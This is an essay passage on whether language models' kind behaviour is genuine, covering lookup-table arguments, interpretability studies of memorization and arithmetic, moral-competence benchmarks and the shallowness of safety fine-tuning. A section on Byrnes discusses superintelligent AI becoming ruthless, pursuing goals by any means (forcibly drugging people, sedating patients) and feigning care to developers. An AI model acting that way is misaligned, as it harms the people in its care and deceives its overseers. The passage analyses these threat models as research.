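Origin matters much more to Yudkowsky. In what he calls the game of Follow-The-Improbability, one traces any great improbability to its source. Suppose a tenth of the robot's possible actions at any moment would be acceptable in a nurse. Acting at random, it would have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting through 100 such moments. When it behaves well all evening, something must have selected its actions.

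Yudkowsky's example is a table that outputs exactly what some human being would say about consciousness. The obvious way to make one is to take a specification of that person's brain and compute its response to every possible input. He notes that this would create a vast number of people, some in extreme pain and most of them insane. The table would then output talk about consciousness because a conscious process had filled it in. Yudkowsky compares it to a cellphone, which transmits talk about consciousness only because there is a person on the line.

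A philosopher might reply that a quantum device filled in the table at random. Yudkowsky asks how anyone found the right table among all the random ones, and places the consciousness in whatever picked it out and said, "Use that one!" If the philosopher insists that somebody drew the right table by luck, he answers that the improbability now comes from the philosopher, who chose to imagine this case. He thinks that if such a draw really happened, the table would not be conscious. He can't recall anyone claiming that a lookup table is conscious, though one reader commented that they had no problem with the idea.

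At the end of the post, Yudkowsky addresses people who expect any powerful AI to be moral, however its makers arrived at it. He argues that an AI that does "improbably nice things" needs an explanation, and that a good one would describe how somebody chose its design from a huge space of possibilities.

For the robot nurse, the game traces its kneeling beside Elsie back to an entry in the list, then to the programmers, and then to Nora, who would have knelt because she wanted Elsie to feel safe. The chain includes real caring, as Yudkowsky would expect.

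But Nora's concern for frightened children is improbable too, since most arrangements of matter have no concerns. Its explanation runs through her upbringing and, further back, natural selection, which does not care about anyone. If caring belonged to whatever first explained the improbability, Nora's concern would not be her own. Follow-The-Improbability is good for finding where the information behind kind behavior came from, but it does not show which links in the causal chain care.

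### Kindness learned from human text

Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that he is ashamed of needing help in the bath. The chatbot answers tactfully and suggests a way for him to wash with less help. Developers trained the chatbot on text by millions of people, some of them kind, and then on the judgments of people who preferred helpful answers, so it isn't obvious whose kindness Tom is receiving.

Block rejects the objection that, by his reasoning, no machine could ever be intelligent because its programmers could always claim the credit. If people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it displays is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. The table is different because its makers thought of each particular reply, so the credit for a clever pun belongs to the programmer who thought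 of it.

On this account, the tact is someone else's if the chatbot is repeating what a person once wrote to somebody in Tom's position, but it may be the chatbot's own if it composed the answer from general things it had learned about shame and bathing. A chatbot trained on human text could do either. Yudkowsky imagines a chatbot that remixes human talk about consciousness without being conscious, and his game traces the talk back to the conscious people who wrote the original text. The game doesn't decide between the two possibilities, because it would lead back to human writers even if a chatbot had learned to be considerate itself.

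Many people nevertheless think that a language model's history is a reason to doubt its apparent mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments of this kind, some of which aim to show that mental states are not needed to explain the model's behavior. By that reasoning, Tom's chatbot types comforting words because its developers trained it to predict text that contains them, so there is no need to suppose that it cares.

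This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one about training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. Explaining Nora's movements in terms of neurons doesn't show that she has no wishes. "Predicting the next word" also covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be an exercise in logic, and a system might learn to reason by practicing such exercises. Similarly, learning to predict what a considerate person would write might involve acquiring some of the states that make people considerate, though it might require only knowledge of them.

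The explanation about training isn't obviously better either. It is simpler, but it would apply equally well if the chatbot had insulted Tom, so it predicts little. The hypothesis that the chatbot wants Tom to feel less ashamed predicts how the chatbot will respond when he changes the subject or makes a joke of it. Grzankowski and colleagues also observe that facts about training are consistent with both superficial pattern matching and a general ability.

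They allow that the argument is stronger against reports of conscious experience. Training on text full of such reports plausibly fully explains why a model produces them, and that explanation competes with the idea that the model really has the experiences. So if the chatbot tells Tom that it has been worried sick about him, its history is a good reason for doubt, though it counts much less against the practical suggestion about the bath.

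Other arguments deny that a model has mental states because it has the wrong kind of history. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that models produce text without any intention to communicate, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's states of mind during training, especially when human preferences serve as the reward. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident about which histories are necessary. Caring does not always require a history of attachment. Sisterly love like Nora's for Tom may depend on a shared childhood, but a good nurse can care about a patient she met this morning.

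Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be reasonable to credit language models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but they urge more caution about consciousness. An undemanding desire for Tom's comfort would count as caring on some of the views described earlier, but not for anyone who thinks caring requires feeling.

### Where learned kindness might give out

The origin of a system's kindness may also help predict how long that kindness will last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a version of Follow-The-Improbability to argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default be callously indifferent to people. An AI that chose its actions at random could not found a company or invent a new science, so if an AI can do such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes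 thinks only two explanations work in practice.

Byrnes distinguishes two sources of an AI's abilities, imitation and consequentialism. He believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from learning to predict what people write, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not. By consequentialism he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfill them. He says that programs that work this way turn harmless-sounding goals into alarming ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human happy by any available means, including drugging them by force. Similarly, a robot nurse that had learned by trial and error to make a patient report that he was comfortable might learn to sedate him.

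Byrnes argues that imitation cannot take a system arbitrarily far beyond what people already know. To go that far, he says, developers will have to rely on consequentialism, either in language models or in some new kind of AI, and the good manners that came from human text will fade as the system learns more from results. If he is right, a model's kindness today is poor evidence of how its successors will behave.

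Readers challenged several steps of the argument. One asked why imitation and consequentialism should be the only options, and Byrnes answered that he would probably have heard of any other route to superintelligence. Another expected that training a model's character would keep it from becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that open-ended learning needs some standard of success to keep it from going wrong, and that with enough learning this standard will overwhelm the original niceness. The reader answered that developers could keep training the model's character as it learned. The reader added that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, and often notice when success at a smaller goal has taken them away from what they care about.

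A third reader argued from human evolution that people who only pretend to care about their friends eventually lose them, because people are good at reading one another. The reader added that developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends can watch a friend. Byrnes doubts that pretending is so hard. He notes that people easily keep two stories apart when they discuss a television character and then the actor, and he thinks most of us find lying emotionally exhausting because we are not sociopaths.

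Humans are an awkward case for Byrnes, since they pursue goals and most of them are not ruthless. He accepts this and attributes it to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. To show that the resulting concern is real, he describes Alice, a retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter, Beth, with no phone or camera and nobody due to arrive before Beth dies. Alice could torture her out of curiosity, do the dishes, or try to make her feel comfortable and loved. Byrnes predicts that more than 90 percent of people in Alice's place would comfort Beth, though they would gain nothing by it. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people like Alice. Byrnes thinks developers could probably find a way to build an AI that is powerful without being ruthless, but that nobody has found one yet.

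## Whether trained networks work like lookup tables

Programmers wrote out the robot nurse's replies, but nobody did this for Tom's chatbot. Its developers chose a design and a body of text, and training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the program predicted the text well. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that such models learn their own strategies during training, and the developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do. So researchers have to find out by experiment whether a trained network works like a lookup table.

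### From a prompt to the next word

Suppose Tom types "I can't sleep because of the". A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, so that the vector for "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. A second step, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a likely one, perhaps "noise", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

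The numbers that control these steps are the model's parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token in millions of documents, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable. Every prompt passes through the same parameters, whereas Block's machine had a separate entry for each conversation. The model does use a table lookup to turn each token into a vector, by copying the row that belongs to that token.

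### How much a network can store

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A very large model has about a trillion parameters, or 10¹².

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a parameter can hold by training small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits to write down. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits the model's predictions saved when used to compress the strings, and they enlarged the dataset until the savings stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across the models, capacity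 was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits. Naming one of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so the model could store the next token for every possible two-token prompt, which needs 10¹⁰ entries, but not for every three-token prompt, which needs 10¹⁵. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't help much, because the model would have only one bit for every 280 of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences.

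This extrapolates a long way, since the models trained on random strings had at most 20 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found a lower rate, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in a different family of small models. But even if a trillion-parameter model could store a billion times more than Morris and colleagues' rate implies, its table would cover prompts of four tokens instead of two.

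So no language model is a total table. One could still be a partial table, with stored replies to common prompts and shallow rules for the rest. Millière and Buckner suggest treating this as the null hypothesis until evidence refutes it, much as psychologists studying animals first ask whether a reflex would explain clever behavior. They note that networks can memorize millions of randomly labeled examples. A model trained on much of the internet may also have seen the answers to the questions used to test it.

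However, the models don't have room to store all their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, the models memorized less and got better at predicting passages they had never seen. One explanation is that a model without room to store passages separately has to store what they have in common. But that might be only stock phrases, so limited space doesn't guarantee that a model learns anything deep.

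### Representations instead of entries

Some critics describe language models in terms that suggest a table. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to reply coherently to unfamiliar inputs. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that models sometimes do something else, which is to use internal representations. Machine learning researchers apply that word to almost anything between input and output, so he gives a stricter account. On his account, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

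1. **Information.** R carries information about z. Formally, the mutual information I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) is greater than zero, where H(R) measures how uncertain R is and H(R | z) how uncertain it remains once z is known.
2. **Exploitability.** The system can use that information. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which would fail this condition for someone who could use it only to soak up spilled milk.
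3. **Behavior.** Using the information enables robust behavior related to z, meaning behavior that would survive small changes in the circumstances.
4. **Role.** R is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody finds their way by it.

Yetman holds that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. In a footnote he restricts them to states that stand for how things are, not how they should be, so a system could meet all four without wanting anything.

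His case against the table view starts from the fact that a table contains only what somebody put into it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. He therefore looks for models that succeed on inputs unlike those in their training, and discusses two early experiments, one on a small model and one on an old model.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on millions of records of Othello games. The records listed moves, such as A4 and E6, but contained no information about the rules or the board. At its best, the network continued games with legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, so it never saw many possible positions, and tested it on the full range of games. It still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time.

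The second is a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on a GPT model. They gave the model sixty examples that paired color codes with color names, such as 255, 165, 0 with "orange", all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time. The model might have memorized such pairs from web pages, so the researchers rotated the colors, giving every code a new name while keeping names of similar colors on codes that were close together. The memorized pairs were now useless, and the model scored 36 percent. When the researchers destroyed this structure by shuffling the names at random, it scored about 13 percent.

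The Othello result is strong evidence against a table of whole games but weaker evidence against shallow rules, since a rule that works in three quarters of the game tree may well work in the rest. Other researchers later concluded that Othello-GPT relies on many separate rules of thumb. The color result is harder to explain by rules fixed in advance, because the correct names depended on a scheme that appeared only in the prompt. But even with three guesses, the model was wrong almost two thirds of the time.

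Yetman himself denies that behavior alone can settle the question. He imagines Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, a trip she has never made from there. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule, such as "take every right turn", that happens to work in her town. The language model BERT did something similar on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to accept any conclusion whose words all appeared in the first sentence. By that rule, "The doctor thanked the nurse" follows from "The nurse thanked the doctor".

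We therefore need to look inside the network, as Neel Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to identify whether each square was empty or held one of the current player's pieces or the opponent's. The probe succeeded, which is evidence for the first two of Yetman's conditions. They then altered the activity so that it represented one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence for the other two conditions. However, the network doesn't always depend on this internal board. Late in a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, and the network often determines its move before it has computed the position.

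### Approximate retrieval

A defender of the table view can drop the requirement that inputs match stored entries exactly. In this version, which Yetman traces to Walid Saba and Subbarao Kambhampati, a language model resembles a fuzzy hash table, which groups inputs by shared features and gives similar outputs for inputs in the same group. It can therefore respond to new inputs.

Yetman's example is a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, but has no entry for "kitty". The letter pairs in "kitty" are ki, it, tt and ty. Three of them also occur in "kitten" and none in "cat", so the program outputs *chaton*, which is a good translation.

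He replies that this is compatible with his view. The program compares new inputs with stored patterns and computes its output from the match, so the buckets plausibly are learned representations. He gives a similar answer to the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Compression, he says, may be how a model comes to form representations.

The reply works, but it involves a large concession. The translation program would also turn "kite" into *chaton*, because ki, it and te all occur in "kitten". The program therefore represents spelling rather than young cats. If buckets like these count as representations, showing that a model has representations doesn't show that its processing is deep, because a shallow mechanism could have representations of surface features. The important question is then what a model's internal states represent, and Yetman deliberately leaves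 that open. He also accepts that memorized entries sometimes drive a model's output.

### A list that became a rule

The clearest case of a network moving from a table to a general method is addition on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks, of the same general type as language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and a network practiced on 30 percent of them. It soon got all of these right and did badly on the others, just as a partial table would. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, its accuracy on the other sums climbed to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

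The team worked out the network's method from its weights. The network treats each number as an angle, adds the angles, and finds the hour that the result points to. On a twelve-hour clock, nine is 270° and five is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. To do this for numbers a and b, the network computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w is a frequency that fixes how far the hand turns for each hour. It combines them with the school identity

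cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The hours next to the correct one score almost as high, so the network uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. The table shows why this helps on a twelve-hour clock, giving the scores for 9 + 5 when one hand turns 30° an hour and another turns 150°.

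| Possible answer | Score at 30° an hour | Score at 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one hand, the correct answer leads its nearest rival by only 0.13. With two, it leads by 1.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on this method by deleting frequencies from the network. Without the five frequencies, it did no better than chance, and without the other 95 percent it did slightly better than before. They also found that the method had formed gradually while the network still seemed to rely on memory. The sudden improvement came only at the end, when weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, removed the memorized answers.

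*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarizes the usual explanation, in which a memorizing solution competes with a general one and weight decay favors the more efficient of the two. A memorized list needs more parameters for every sum it stores, while the clock method uses the same parameters for all of them. This account correctly predicted that a network that has learned the general method can return to memorizing if it goes on training with too few examples.

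*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from "rote memorization to principled understanding". "Understanding" may be too strong a word for a network that can do only one kind of sum. But the network has the kind of shared structure that functionalists say Block's table lacks, since damaging the five frequencies ruins its answers across the full range of sums.

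### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to do the arithmetic, and they could match 91 percent of these neurons to a simple rule. Given "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range.

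Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. If one neuron favors answers from 150 to 180, another favors answers ending in 8, and a third favors answers from 140 to 165, only 158 gets support from all three. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed one kind of rule, accuracy on the sums where the rule applied fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

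A bag of heuristics can handle sums that weren't in the model's training data, which a partial lookup table can't. But it also fails in ways an algorithm wouldn't, because some neurons miss cases they should cover. One neuron, for example, responds to most even numbers but not to 226.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three similar models and found something closer to the clock. The models represent each number by its position on a helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed one number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal state for that number with its state for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. When they inserted only the part of that state that the helix captures, the score still rose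 by up to 7.21.

These two accounts may be less opposed than they sound. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 implements a rule of thumb, and it also detects a position on a circle that numbers go around once every 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circular features exist but think they are only part of the mechanism. Both teams reject the idea that the models store a list of sums.

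GPT-J had plenty of room for a table of simple sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Storing every answer would take about 80,000 bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of a model with 6 billion parameters, by Morris and colleagues' estimate. Yet GPT-J got almost one sum in five wrong. So a network may have space for a table without containing one, and measurements of capacity set only an upper limit on what it has memorized.

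Anthropic's researchers found both a lookup table and a procedure in the same calculation by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their 2025 study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traces how features, which are interpretable patterns of activity inside the model, produce its answers. A review of the study describes "lookup table" features in the model's addition. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favors answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, this feature narrows the answer to 5, 15, 25 and so on, so something else has to supply the rough size of the sum. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division in other models, where MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

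People also combine memorized facts with general rules. Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, then carries the 1 by a general rule. Using a small memorized table for part of the procedure doesn't mean they can't add.

### Removing what a model has memorized

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate memorized material from general abilities in a model's weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights shift in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many kinds of text rely on and low in directions that matter only for one memorized passage. The researchers deleted the low-curvature directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and tested what it could still do.

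| Task | Accuracy kept after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages word for word | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning sometimes improved, while recitation almost disappeared. The effect on factual recall was in between, with the largest losses on rare facts. The model's accuracy hardly changed on well-known relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on who runs a given company.

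Merullo and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the arithmetic result. The model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for little else. In the second case, low curvature would indicate specialization, not memorization. Their method therefore measures how widely the model uses a piece of its machinery, which is related to, but different from, whether it looks things up.

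Other researchers have looked for the difference in a model's activity instead of its weights. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave a small model 200 mathematical problems and 200 trivia questions, and a single direction in its internal activity separated the two groups almost perfectly. In a version of the model with further training in mathematics, the groups were just as easy to separate, but the direction had turned by about 60 degrees. This is weak evidence about how models reach their answers, because a simple program using only the words in each question could tell the groups apart 96 percent of the time. The direction may only reflect that a question is about mathematics.

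Merullo and colleagues observe that models' success on new problems near the limits of human ability is strong evidence that memorization does not fully explain their performance. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. Nobody had written a proof before, so the models could not simply have retrieved one.

### From table to general procedure

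There may be no sharp line between looking an answer up and working it out. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) makes this point about the basic operation of neural networks, in which a layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix of weights W. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the layer seems to combine them. But the result is also the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one of the inputs, so the layer seems to retrieve stored columns in different amounts. Both describe the same arithmetic. If one input is 1 and the others are 0, the layer copies out a column, as a lookup table would. It is an open question whether any test of the mechanism could cleanly separate looking up from working out.

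It is more useful to ask how far a network's method of answering generalizes beyond its training examples than to ask whether the network is a lookup table, and the answer is a matter of degree.

| How the network answers | Example | What it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Recites a stored passage | A famous quotation | Prompts that closely match the stored text |
| Retrieves a stored fact | The capital of France | Questions about that fact in many wordings |
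| Retrieves by resemblance | *Chaton* for "kitty" | New inputs that look like old ones |
| Combines many narrow rules | 226 − 68 in Llama3-8B | New inputs, as long as enough of the rules work |
| Follows one general procedure | The 113-hour clock | Every input of that kind |

Block's machine belongs in the top row, even though its table covers every conversation of up to an hour. It covers them all only because it has an enormous number of entries, each of which handles a single case.

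A single network can sit at several points on this scale. Nanda and colleagues' network moved from the top to the bottom during training. OLMo-2 could recite passages and also reason about the rules of a made-up language that appeared only in the prompt. It can even use different methods within one answer. Merullo and colleagues asked it how many sheep three cities have in total if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. After they deleted its low-curvature directions, the model gave the same reasoning word for word and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260.

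## Whether the caring behavior of language models is shallow

The chatbot's tactful answer to Tom about the bath could be a stored reply, or it could come from a shallow rule, such as "express sympathy when a message mentions shame", or from a general internal state that tracks how Tom is doing and affects the chatbot's replies whatever he talks about. All three would produce the same reply about the bath, so researchers have to look for situations where their replies would differ.

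### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's grocer, who is honest out of self-interest, has the performance without the competence. Most existing tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that these tests focus on whether a model's verdicts match human judgments.

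Haas and colleagues call one of the main obstacles the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. Block made a similar point about his machine, but he stipulated that its behavior would never reveal the imitation, whereas a facsimile inside a real network is bound to be incomplete and should fail somewhere.

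Haas and colleagues propose tests to find out where models' caring behavior is shallow. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the tests in an article about the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. Models have in effect memorized the published moral tests and the commentary on them, so researchers need questions that no model has seen. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, as would happen if the man's own father had donated the sperm. A model that reacted only to the words for family relationships might mistake this for incest.

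Researchers should also ask the same question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. They should change one detail at a time, too. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should change when the surprise party is added and stay the same when only the day changes. A model relying on stored answers would fail on new questions, and one relying on shallow rules would fail when the details vary.

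May doubts that any current system is morally competent but thinks future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of its own. A good result may therefore reflect only the standpoint that a particular prompt evoked.

Competence in this sense is not enough for caring. Tom's cousin Victor, who fakes devotion to get the house, would pass all of these tests, because he needs to know exactly what matters to Tom to fake it well. Failing the tests would be fairly good evidence that a system doesn't care, since it is hard to care about people without being able to tell what matters to them, but passing is much weaker evidence that it does.

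### Noticing what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on whether models notice morally important facts. In the first, six models and a group of lay people responded to twelve scenarios from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and named any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair.

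From these choices the researchers estimated a score, β, for each model, with the lay people's score fixed at zero. The estimated chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to a lay person's is

e^β / (1 + e^β).

GPT-4o's score for identifying relevant features was 0.33, which gives 1.39 / 2.39, or 58 percent.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new scenarios, removing morally loaded language and burying the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The table gives the chance, calculated from the published scores, that a judge would prefer the model's list of relevant features. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the lay people.

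| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |

No model beat the lay people at noticing what mattered in the new scenarios, and three did worse. But once the models had a list of features, they were about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

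The models did worse on the new scenarios, which favors the view that they rely on shallow rules. Writers of moral scenarios usually leave out anything irrelevant and choose verbs such as "steal" and "lie", so a model can identify the moral features from the wording. Stored answers may explain part of the first result, because the published scenarios could have been in the training data. But the new scenarios were unfamiliar, noisier and more neutrally worded, and the experiment can't show which of these changes hurt the models. The judges may also have been reacting to style. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and scored no better than lay people, so either lay people are very good at this task or the judges could not recognize expertise.

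The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones in a follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, and got more favorable results. They generated 1,000 cases and made noisy copies by adding irrelevant details, an emotional story about something else, or an unrelated chat history. A program then measured how similar in meaning each model's lists of features were for the clean and noisy versions. The noise often changed how many features the models listed, but the content stayed much the same.

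A general ability to pick out what matters would produce this stability. However, the test compares each model only with itself, so a model with a stock list of considerations for each type of case would look just as stable. The measure of similarity is also crude. Zhu and Lazar (2026) used a similar one in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and warned that it is not sensitive to normative content, so two considerations can score as alike and still differ on the point that matters. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. This is compatible with the stability finding, since a model could list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

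### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning and does not require any particular verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios and weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model then checked the reasoning each tested model wrote before its final answer against these criteria. The researchers used half the scenarios and kept the rest private so that later models could not train on them. The averages below are for fourteen models.

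| What the criteria ask of the reasoning | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81% |
| Sets out a clear process | 54% |
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 53% |
| Helps with the decision | 50% |
| Explains how the considerations bear on one another | 48% |

In one scenario about AI tutors for young chess players, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that relying on the tutor could weaken the students' own thinking and so hurt them in the coming tournament, but GPT-5-mini did. Scores on the benchmark were almost unrelated to scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so the models were not simply applying a general reasoning skill.

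From this pattern, models seem to have learned a shallow rule, roughly "don't recommend anything harmful", which developers train hard for, and less beyond it. But criteria about harm are also easier to satisfy, because when a criterion describes something bad, a model only has to leave it out. The gap between the model scores and a perfect score also means less than it seems to. In a check on the benchmark, reasoning that experts wrote to be excellent scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

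Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underrated the models because the experts had listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write one analysis. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0 percent of the experts' content, compared with 70.9 percent for its ordinary answers. They also found that 44 percent of the experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics to fit the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

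Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know more about morality than their answers had shown, which counts against the idea that the models have only a few crude rules. The results for small models complicate this. LLaMA 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, captured 81.2 percent, and LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion, captured 86.2 percent, which is more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6. This knowledge may be easy to acquire from text, or a long list of stock considerations may match most of any rubric. In either case, the ability to list what matters does little to distinguish models. Zhu and Lazar also separate having moral knowledge from organizing it into a reasonable answer, and acting on it is a further step.

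### How deep safety training goes

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually put it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behavior. Some of this is safety training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Researchers can measure its effect by running the tuned model and the original through the same reply, word by word, and comparing the probabilities that each assigns to the next word. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

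D = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) ),

where p(w) is the probability that the tuned model gives to word w, q(w) is the probability that the original gives it, and the sum runs over all the words. It is zero when the two models agree.

Suppose only two words are possible at each point. At the start of a reply to a dangerous request, the original model might give "Sorry" a probability of 10 percent and "Sure" 90 percent, while the tuned model gives them 95 and 5. D is then about 2.0. Thirty words later, the original might be split 60 to 40 between two words and the tuned model 65 to 35. D is then about 0.005, so the two models' predictions at that point are almost the same.

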